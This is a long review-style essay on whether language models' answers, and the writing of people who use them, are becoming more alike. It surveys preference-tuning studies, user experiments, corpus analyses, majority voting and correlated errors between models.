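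Comparing one model with dozens of web authors is uneven, but it is the right comparison for a reader who asks a chatbot instead of searching the web. It doesn't measure whether different companies' models make the same claims.

Qiu and colleagues found that models repeat themselves more, which seems to conflict with the rising variety here, but the two groups tested different models and used different prompting methods. Qiu and colleagues sent exactly the same request many times, while Wright and colleagues kept rewording theirs. A newer model could answer one wording almost identically each time and still give more varied answers than an older model across 200 wordings.

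### Whether default prompts understate variety

Most of the other audits sent short requests with no background. Real users mention their job, their town or what they have already tried, so the answers they get probably vary more than the answers in those audits.

Asking models to be creative makes their answers somewhat more varied. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible, variety on the Alternative Uses Task rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human 0.74. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.49, so some of the gain may come from any change to the instruction. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise reports that creative prompting made individual ideas more novel but that models from different providers still converged, mostly on digital and technological solutions.

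When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, the answers became much more varied by embedding measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea made up about 35 percent of classifiable answers, down from 48 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Default prompts somewhat understate how varied models' answers can be, but in these tests better prompts did not make the answers as varied as people's.

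### Which results bear on preference tuning

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it, whereas the earlier comparisons were between finished models. One tuned version was Meta's own, and the other three came from successive stages of Tülu 3, a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model chose fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 7. The tuned versions chose 7 far more often.

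In a game of hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place and an opponent who knew its probabilities searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would escape about 86 percent of the time. The larger base model escaped 76 percent of the time. That fell to 53 percent after imitation training (SFT) and to 35 percent after further preference tuning (DPO), so each stage made the model easier to predict.

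West and Potts also held four poetry contests. Human judges rated a base-model poem the most original every time, but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences were more closely related to pleasantness than to originality. This fits the theory that raters reward familiar writing, although each contest had only 15 poems.

This experiment used one base model, so it can't show directly why different companies' models give similar answers, but it suggests how they could do so without copying one another. Suppose two companies' base models each choose 7 with a probability of 20 percent and each of the other ten numbers with a probability of 8 percent. Their answers match about 10 percent of the time. If tuning raises every probability to the fourth power and rescales, both models choose 7 about 80 percent of the time, and their answers match 64 percent of the time. If one base model had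 favored 7 and the other 4, the same tuning would make their answers match less often.

Qiu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The embedding distance between the two was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference tuning brought their content about a third closer together, while their headings and their opening and closing phrases ended up more different. But the Allen Institute developed both models, so shared data or methods may explain part of the convergence.

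To study the scores that guide this training, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and from language models used as judges. The scores correlated less well with human ratings when people rated answers about equally or disagreed about them. A reward model that gives unequal scores to equally liked answers will push a language model toward the higher-scoring one, though people don't prefer it. But some drop in correlation is inevitable when the answers differ little in quality, and the researchers did not test the effect of training a model on these scores.

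### Four causes that are hard to separate

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the similarity between models to how companies build them, citing overlapping web text, similar training objectives and overlapping fine-tuning. These causes are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, partly because companies keep the details of their training secret.

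If shared web text is the main cause, different companies' base models should already favour the same answers. The river metaphor is common in human writing, which fits this explanation. The most direct test would be to compare base models from different companies, but none of these audits did so.

Companies may also train on one another's outputs, deliberately or because the web is now full of them. That should produce shared phrases as well as shared ideas. The iPhone descriptions are consistent with this, but their phrases are so common in advertising that both models could have learned them from people. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were unusually similar to other companies' models, as we would expect if those companies had trained on OpenAI's outputs, but so were Alibaba's. Models' wording has diverged slightly since 2024, which does not support the idea that copying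 is making them steadily more alike.

If companies gave their human raters similar instructions, their models would converge during preference tuning, as Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 did. The models could converge in the same way even if the instructions were quite different, because raters might still share a taste for pleasant, familiar text.

Companies also compete on the same benchmarks. West and Potts found that the versions of Llama with better scores on a popular leaderboard tended to be worse at giving unpredictable answers. Davey and colleagues found that models that translated into a language better gave less varied answers in that language. Pressure from shared benchmarks could explain both results, but so could more capable models making fewer strange mistakes.

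Among the causes of this similarity, tuning toward the same benchmarks or the same raters' tastes matches Scott's forest better than training on shared web text does. Companies that tune this way are like landowners who all plan by the same yield tables, whereas shared web text involves no common measure of quality.

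## Experiments with people who write with AI help

Researchers test whether the similarity of models' answers carries over to the work of people who use them. They ask people to write on the same topic and choose at random who gets help from a model, because people who seek out AI help may already write differently from people who don't. They then compare the two groups' ratings to see whether the help made the texts better, and compare the texts within each group to see whether it made them more alike.

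### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people in Britain write eight-sentence adventure stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone. Others could ask GPT-4 for either one three-sentence story idea or up to five, and 88 percent of those with this option asked for at least one. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

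Stories by writers who could get five ideas from an AI scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories by people writing alone, and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable the story was. Those are gains of about 0.3 and 0.5 points on the nine-point scale. For writers who could get one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 percent. Less creative writers, as measured by a test that asked them to name ten unrelated words, benefited most, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

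Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. They also report these increases as 10.7 and 8.9 percent, but those are percentages of the 8.10-point range between the highest and lowest similarity scores among people writing alone, not of the stories' similarity. The percentages depend on the two most extreme stories. If one very odd story had stretched the range to 12 points, the same 0.87-point increase would have been about 7 percent.

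The assisted stories also resembled GPT-4's ideas about 5 percent more than the unassisted ones did, so the writers seem to have borrowed from those ideas. But GPT-4 received the same one-line request for every writer on a topic, and the writers couldn't tell it what kind of story they had in mind. People who can describe what they want might get more varied ideas.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI's ideas, but the writers' work as a whole becomes less varied.

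### Writing with a base model and with a tuned one

GPT-4 had already been through post-training, so the story experiment can't show whether tuning made its ideas alike. Padmakumar and He came closer to testing this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). They gave writers two models: davinci, the base model that janus had tested, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback.

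Padmakumar and He hired 38 Americans with experience in writing or copyediting. In each session, a writer produced three short argumentative essays on different topics, one alone, one with a base model and one with a tuned model. This gave 100 essays for each way of writing, on ten topics such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. When writers pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text. Writers relied on the two models about equally, accepting suggestions about 70 percent of the time. The base model wrote 36 percent of the average essay and the tuned model 32 percent.

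| | Alone | With base model | With tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of main points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Overlap among the five suggestions | none | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The overlap scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A language model first summarized each essay as a list of about seven points. The share of distinct points depends on how similar two points must be to count as one, but the tuned model's essays had the lowest share at every threshold the researchers tried.

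Essays written with the tuned model overlapped 8 percent more than essays written without AI. With the base model the increase was 3 percent, small enough to be chance, though an experiment this size could miss a small effect. Essays written with the tuned model were also significantly more alike than those written with the base model, which is the more important comparison here.

Because the software recorded every keystroke, Padmakumar and He could separate what people typed from what the models supplied. People's own phrases and arguments were about as varied with one model as with the other. The extra repetition came from the tuned model's text.

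This is the best evidence so far that tuning makes users' work more alike, but it does not completely isolate the effect of tuning. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so the two also differed in their original training. A cleaner experiment would compare one base model with its own tuned versions, as studies without users have done.

The writers also gained little in exchange for the lost variety. The researchers rated ten essays from each group for relevance, grammar and depth and found no significant differences, though this sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement. The foresters Scott describes, by contrast, got more timber from their first spruce crop.

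### Indian and American writers with autocomplete

A model may also pull one group's writing toward another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. The participants wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, each up to ten words long.

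The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays from the same country also became more alike. A simple classifier could tell which country an essay came from for 90.6 percent of essays written without AI and 83.5 percent of those written with it. For the emails alone, which rarely call for mentioning dishes or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, not much better than guessing. So the suggestions changed how people wrote as well as what they mentioned.

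The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant who wrote alone chose sushi, but it appeared in three of the assisted essays. Most people ignored these suggestions and named their own favourites, though they sometimes described them more generically. One person writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another, writing with AI, accepted a line about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

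Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted essays from India and the United States with unassisted essays from the other country. AI moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing toward unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. They conclude that the model favours Western styles. Part of the difference may instead have arisen because the Indian participants took 53 percent of their text from the model, while the Americans took 42 percent. The researchers also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent in their statistical tests, although the essays came from only 118 people, so the results are less certain than they appear.

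### The average effect across 19 studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. The same authors' conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, about 63 percent of assisted works are closer to the rest of their group than the average unassisted work is to its own group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, did not explain the increase.

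The average covers quite different tasks. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. There was no strong evidence that the effect differed among open tasks, writing and visual art.

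Convergence on a practical problem may do little harm if people converge on the best solutions, but researchers cannot tell whether they did by measuring similarity alone. Convergence is harder to defend in stories and personal essays.

In a few of the studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work was still more alike than other people's. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, going back to writing alone would not immediately restore the lost variety. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common.

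### Two assistants instead of one

One recent experiment found an arrangement with no measurable loss. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed short essays by 247 people. Some wrote alone, some had help from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and some had help from both, with each model given its own job, such as raising counterarguments or checking the evidence.

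The average similarity between ideas was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. On a five-point quality scale, essays scored 0.33 points higher with one assistant and 0.23 points higher with two than those written alone. GPT-5.2 scored the essays and may give higher scores to those it helped to improve, although its rankings agreed fairly well with those of human raters.

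The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). If it is real, the experiment can't show whether it came from using two companies' models or from giving them separate jobs. The assistants gave only brief feedback and left the writing to the person, which may be why even a single one had such a small effect. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one.

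Even an average increase as small as 0.013 could come from a cluster of writers who share an idea. Suppose 20 of 100 writers take up the same idea while the other 80 each have their own. Only about 4 percent of all pairs share an idea. If sharing one raises a pair's similarity from 0.7 to 0.9, the overall average rises by 0.008, even though a fifth of the essays make the same point. The same rise could also occur if everyone's writing became slightly more alike, which would matter less to a reader.

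### Rewards for originality

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) argue that earlier experiments gave people little reason to be original and too few ways to use the model. In their own trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. Within each half, some could earn a bonus for originality and the others for technical quality.

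People edited a lot. The model's first complete drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, and many of its stories began with the narrator waking up. Even after editing, assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 embedding tests. Jo and Raghavan's tests corrected for the overlap between pairs, which Agarwal and colleagues had ignored.

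Paying for originality made the assisted pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. It had no clear effect on the assisted stories, and assisted writers still produced less varied work than people working alone. Their texts also scored somewhat lower for technical quality. The results support a milder version of the worry about homogenization, although Jo and Raghavan present them as a contrast to it.

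In the story trial, people who kept little of the model's text produced stories about as varied as those of people who wrote alone. This doesn't prove that keeping less would help everyone, because people chose how much to keep, and independent-minded writers may have kept less. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more, so practice with the tools did not seem to preserve variety.

### Who comes up with the ideas

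The stage at which the model helps may matter. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote metaphors with different kinds of AI help. Most of the loss of variety occurred when the model supplied the ideas. People writing in English as a second language produced a more varied collection than native speakers did, and people writing in native languages other than English produced the most varied one. This advantage remained with AI help only when people still came up with the ideas themselves.

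Jo and Raghavan's story writers seem to be a counterexample, since they spent up to five minutes planning before they could use the model and their stories still became more alike. But 91 percent of those with AI then asked it for at least one complete draft, which could easily have replaced the plot they had planned. Planning first may not preserve variety if writers can abandon their plans with so little effort.

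### Old models, short sessions and shared prompts

Many of these results come from models that few people still use. Padmakumar and He's tuned model dates from 2022, and even some experiments published in 2026 used older, smaller models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gave 55 of its 100 essay writers GPT-4o mini. Experiments with GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also found the effect. Their tasks differ too much from the earlier ones to show whether it has grown or shrunk.

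The sessions were also short, from five minutes for each of Kumar's essays to about 25 for Jo and Raghavan's stories. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year might learn to resist its habits or might pick them up. Padmakumar and He found no change in people's own phrasing but warn that repeated use could have a different effect.

Participants in these experiments wrote on a few set topics, and those in the same group who had AI help usually all used the same model. Real users choose their own topics, which should make their writing more varied. But millions of them use the same few models, and an employee in a hurry may edit less carefully than a paid participant with a researcher watching.

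Online volunteers may also use AI when they are not supposed to. Doshi and Hauser dropped three people who admitted doing so from the unassisted group, and Jo and Raghavan blocked people from switching browser tabs. Any undetected use would make the unassisted group's texts more alike, so the experiments would understate how much AI increases similarity.

In nearly all of this research, a person is in charge and the model makes suggestions. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in some newer workflows, AI runs most of the process and a person contributes at one stage. This matters because in Jo and Raghavan's study, much of the variety in the final texts appeared only after people started changing what the model wrote.

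## Whether published writing has become more alike

The experiments on AI-assisted writing used short sessions and a few set topics. Researchers study whether ordinary writing has changed too by comparing texts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### Stories, local news and research abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 880,000 texts from seven collections. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. The first of the paper's three studies follows three collections month by month from January 2018: 318,490 short stories from Reddit, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from the preprint site arXiv.

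The researchers scored each text's complexity in five ways. Four scores measure vocabulary, such as the proportion of different words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. The researchers then calculated how widely the scores varied among each month's texts, which they call the variance of writing complexity. For example, if three abstracts have 40, 50 and 60 different words in every hundred, and three later ones have 45, 50 and 55, the average is the same but the variance has fallen by three-quarters.

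This variance measures style, so two stories can have identical scores without sharing a plot or a phrase. Some of the vocabulary scores also depend on length, so variance can fall merely because texts become more similar in length.

| Collection | Variance before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Falling |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling |
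| arXiv abstracts | Falling | No clear change | Falling nearly three times as fast |

Sourati and colleagues write that ChatGPT's release coincided with a sharp drop in variety, but only one of the three collections, Patch, had a sharp drop. ChatGPT is a less convincing cause of that drop than of the gradual declines in the other two, because new tools spread gradually and few local reporters can have been using it within weeks of its release.

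The researchers estimated how much of the text AI had written using Binoculars, a program that flags text whose words a language model can predict unusually well. In benchmark tests it catches more than 95 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags less than 1 percent of human ones. It is less clear how well it works on text that a person drafted and a model revised, and many people probably use AI this way.

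The researchers then tested whether the flagged share in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for the abstracts (p = 0.036) and the Reddit stories (p = 0.002), but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the main test fitted 41 coefficients to 62 months of data. Even a solid result would show only that changes in the flagged share tended to precede changes in variance.

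### What AI editing removes

Sourati and colleagues also ran a controlled test, so that they didn't have to guess who had used AI. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral requests such as "Rephrase the following text". The paper's headline figure, a 21 to 50 percent fall in variance, comes from this test and not from published writing. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation of the scores fell by only 11 to 29 percent.

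The main results cover 12 combinations of model, request and collection. Variance in the writers' style fell significantly in ten of them. It also fell in an eleventh, though that could have been due to chance, and rose in the twelfth, where Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The meaning of the texts hardly changed, since 87 percent of the rewrites had an embedding similarity to the original above 0.95.

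The effect should be smaller in published writing, because only some authors use AI. If AI rewrites a fifth of the texts and lowers their variance by 30 percent, the variance of the whole collection falls by 6 percent. It falls by less if the rewritten texts also become more complex on average than the rest.

The second study tested whether rewriting hides clues to the author's traits. The researchers trained classifiers to predict these traits from speeches in the US Congress, Facebook posts, student essays and reactions to news stories, all by people whose age, politics, personality or values were on record. They then ran the classifiers on rewritten versions of the texts. Accuracy fell by an average of six points on a scale where 100 is perfect.

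That loss is large for classifiers that had scored only 11 to 20 points above chance. The score fell from 35 to 26 for age group, where chance was 24, and from 69 to 62 for gender, where chance was 50. But the classifiers had learned only from unedited text, so some of the clues may have survived in another form.

The third study looked at individual clues, and some of the losses it reports are tiny. A Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the link between pronoun use and extraversion among those that AI weakened. The correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it statistically insignificant. The gap between men's and women's use of negative-emotion words shrank more clearly, from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09.

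### AI's vocabulary in the news

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) looked for words that AI overuses. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, had GPT-4.1 mini complete each one from its first half, and compared the model's endings with the originals. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and the journalists used it in 16. Verbs with that meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

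Juzek then counted each language's 20 most overused words in real news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1 percent on average, while the frequency of control words, which the model and the journalists had used about equally often, fell by 4.5 percent. The overused words became 25.5 percent more common in English and 70.8 percent more common in German. They became less common in eight languages, including Japanese, where their frequency fell by 29.9 percent.

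The control words make it less likely that a general change in the news caused the rise, but they can't rule it out. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek had no record of where each sentence came from. Juzek also tracked a selection of AI-associated words in ten languages with data back to 2012. Some may have been becoming more common before ChatGPT, but the increase after 2022 was much steeper.

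A word can become more common without making texts more alike. If journalists who always wrote "stress" start writing "emphasize" half the time, their vocabulary becomes more varied. Juzek does not claim that languages are becoming more similar overall, and cites a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear homogenization. The total vocabulary of scientific abstracts from three disciplines grew from about 8,000 words to 12,000 within months of ChatGPT's release, according to Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’*.

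### More varied words, fewer ideas

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared the words and ideas in personal statements by 372,793 applicants to US universities before and after ChatGPT. The later essays used more varied words, but sentences within each essay were closer in meaning, as were essays by different applicants. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, apparently because of their richer vocabulary. As in Scott's forest, quality seemed to improve while variety declined.

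Three controlled experiments by the same researchers produced a similar pattern, which supports AI as a cause. But in June 2023 the US Supreme Court also ended race-conscious admissions, while allowing applicants to write about how race had affected their lives. That could have changed the subjects applicants chose, especially among minority applicants, whose essays changed most.

The evidence for scientific papers is weaker. *AI makes you more creative. Until you stop* (Ghauri, 2026) describes an analysis of 419,000 academic papers published before and after ChatGPT's release. Authors who used AI published more, and in higher-ranked journals. Without AI, their creativity reportedly fell below its original level, which the researchers call a "creativity scar". Papers alone are poor evidence of such a scar because they don't record when an author stopped using AI.

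*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave 31 of 61 students ChatGPT for five days of creative tasks and then took it away. Their scores fell back to about the level of the students who had never had it, but not below. A month later, though, their ideas were still more alike than the other students' ideas, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. If this result holds up in larger groups, using ChatGPT makes people's ideas less varied even after they stop, but doesn't make them worse at creative tasks.

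AI may also lead scientists to converge on the same subjects, but that need not involve writing. Zou (2026) reports in *Study says AI narrows research focus* on an analysis of 41.3 million papers from nearly 50 years. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but AI-assisted research covered a narrower range of topics. Chatbots can explain little of this, because most of the period predates them. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied language models and found that using them led researchers to more diverse earlier work.

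### Comparison groups and natural experiments

A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Pretzsch and colleagues had a similar problem with the German forest plots. The computer science abstracts may have become more alike because many more researchers began writing about the same language models after 2022.

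Pesquisa FAPESP reports that 454 words became far more common in the scientific literature in 2024, mostly verbs and adjectives associated with a style of writing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, about 190 words became far more common, mostly nouns such as "lockdown". A new topic brings new nouns, but it doesn't explain a surge in "unparalleled" and "invaluable", so AI is by far the most likely cause of the new vocabulary. These word counts don't show whether AI also made the papers more alike.

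*Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) compares non-native English speakers with native speakers, who were less exposed to AI. It uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the less exposed group from the change in the more exposed one, so that influences affecting both equally cancel out. After ChatGPT's release, abstracts by non-native speakers had fewer writing errors and fewer rare words, and the researchers found no comparable shift in the years before. However, the data end in May 2023, and native speakers could use ChatGPT too, so the method measures only the extra effect on people who needed more help with English.

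Those people may welcome convergence. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) links AI assistance to writing that is closer to American scientific English, and treats this as both a way to lower language barriers and a risk to diversity. Some of the lost variety is presumably awkward grammar, much as some of the variety that post-training removes from a model is error.

Language groups are an imperfect stand-in for AI use. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares institutions in different language settings but does not attribute the change to AI, because every researcher could use the tools and the data don't record who did.

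A sudden loss of access would be a better test. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for most of April 2023, after its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. If ChatGPT was making Italian writing more uniform, that writing should have become more varied during the ban, compared with writing in countries that kept access. Forum posts and news articles would suit this test better than research papers, which take months to write. Italians who got around the ban would make any effect look smaller.

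### Writers who avoid sounding like AI

Culture may correct itself, because as AI prose becomes common, readers learn to recognize it and distinctive writers stand out more. Nature's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression* mentions that researchers have identified writers whose styles remain distinctively human, perhaps because these writers value authenticity over efficiency. Incentives can also help, as they did with Jo and Raghavan's sales pitches.

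Word counts offer some support. Juzek cites research suggesting that the most conspicuous AI words may become less common after public scrutiny, while other words typical of AI writing keep becoming more common. Writers may be removing the best-known AI words and keeping the rest of the style. But newer models may also use those words less often, in which case the decline would not be evidence that writers are resisting AI's influence.

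Sourati and colleagues expect uniformity to increase, partly because developers will train new models on AI-influenced text. The data described here cannot settle this disagreement, because a few distinctive writers could coexist with a general loss of variety, and both Sourati's and Juzek's collections end by 2024, too early to show any later backlash.

### Why the cause cannot be traced to preference tuning

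In published writing, unlike in the laboratory experiments, people chose their own subjects, decided how much to edit, and often had a job or a university place at stake. Their vocabulary still changed, and in several collections their style became more uniform. The evidence that their ideas converged is more limited and comes mainly from the admissions essays.

None of these records can isolate the effect of preference tuning, because they have no untuned comparison group. The popular chatbots had all been through several kinds of post-training, and hardly anyone writes with a base model. ChatGPT's release also gave millions of people access to the same few models at once, and a base model with that many users might have spread its own patterns of writing. Sourati and colleagues blame both text prediction, which favours common phrasing, and the tastes of a limited group of annotators, but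 they do not test the two separately.

Juzek's comparison of different companies' models is a little more informative. The rankings of overused English words for GPT-4.1 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku had a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation between GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini was only 0.46. If raters everywhere were pushing models toward the same vocabulary, Gemini's ranking should have been closer to the others. But the companies also use different training text, so the gap could have arisen before any tuning.

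A researcher could adapt Juzek's method to test the effect of tuning more directly. A base model and its tuned version would finish the same news sentences, and the researcher would list the words that only the tuned version overuses. If those words spread after 2022 while the words the base model overuses did not, tuning would be the likelier source of the new vocabulary.

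## What is lost when outputs become alike

Writing can become more uniform without leaving anyone worse off. In Scott's account, the spruce forest that foresters planted for timber eventually produced less of it. The equivalent harm for language models would be fewer solved problems or worse decisions.

### When sixteen attempts are little better than one

A developer can have a model attempt a problem several times and keep its most frequent answer, a method called majority voting. Karouzos and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. The Olmo 3 base model got 56.0 percent right on a single attempt and 80.4 percent with voting. The finished Think model rose from 93.0 to 93.4 percent.

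The tuned model gained almost nothing from voting, but it had little left to gain, since no model found a right answer to more than 97 percent of the problems even counting all 16 attempts. A single attempt by the tuned model also beat a vote among 16 attempts by the base model, so the tuned model is the better choice for school mathematics.

A fairer test compares models that are equally accurate. On algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning blocked and an RL-Zero model trained without imitation or preference tuning each got about 49 percent right on one attempt. Voting across several attempts raised accuracy by 7 points for the first and 15 for the second, whose right answers were about twice as varied. This is some evidence that variety makes voting more effective, although blocking a model's reasoning is unusual and may have affected its mistakes in other ways.

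Varied mistakes have some value because they are easier to outvote when a model attempts a question many times and its most common answer is chosen. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time. If its wrong answers are spread over six alternatives at 10 percent each, the right answer will usually win a vote among many attempts. If its wrong answers are all the same, a vote among 15 attempts will choose that wrong answer about 79 percent of the time, and a larger vote will choose it even more often.

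On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models settling confidently on the misconception. But voting also lowered the base model's score from 10.0 to 8.6 percent, nearly as much as the finished Think model's drop from 8.6 to 6.9. The base model's answers are much more varied, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. The base model had probably already learned the misconceptions from human writing.

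### Whether reward training limits what a model can solve

When a program can check a model's answers, one correct attempt is enough, even if wrong answers are more common. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) beat their base models when each had a few attempts but did worse when each had many. They argued that this training makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

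Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. A tuned model has a 90 percent chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 5 problems and the tuned model about 72. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves practically all 100, while the tuned model still solves only 80.

Karouzos and colleagues did not see this reversal in mathematics, but they tested no more than 16 attempts. Within 16 attempts, all six RL-Zero models solved more algebra and geometry problems than the base model. In geometry, they solved 52 to 58 percent and the base model solved 50 percent. A reversal did occur between two tuned models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. With one attempt, Think solved 87.7 percent and Instruct 81.2 percent, but with 16 attempts, Think solved 95.7 percent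 and Instruct 98.2 percent.

A win at a very high k (the number of attempts per problem) may not mean much in practice. Any model that gives every text some small probability will eventually write any proof, but nobody can wait that long. The practical measure is how many problems a model solves with the computing power someone can afford.

Tuned models have still helped to find new methods. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models repeatedly rewrite programs and automatic tests decide which versions to build on. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. This result doesn't show whether a more varied model would have found the method sooner, but someone could test that by running a base model in the same system with the same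 computing budget.

Because a program can check an algorithm like this one, it is worth making many attempts and discarding the failures. A research report has no such test, and if a model uses only its first idea, a better one may go undiscovered.

### Models that share mistakes

A user who doubts one model's answer can ask another to check it, but this works less well if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different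 companies.

Random picking is too low a baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If wrong answers to a question split 70, 20 and 10 percent among three options, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer 54 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Mistakes in the answer key would also make two models that both found the right answer appear to share an error.

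Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right would agree on about 65 percent of them if their answers were independent. If they agree on 80 percent instead, their similarity is about 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy. The rise was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions. This is consistent with post-training making models more alike, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from other differences between the models.

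An AI checker misses more errors when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of its answers wrong, and the checker is also wrong on half of those questions. If the two give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, the checker will approve wrong answers to about 1.7 percent of all questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of them, it will approve wrong answers to 3 percent of all questions.

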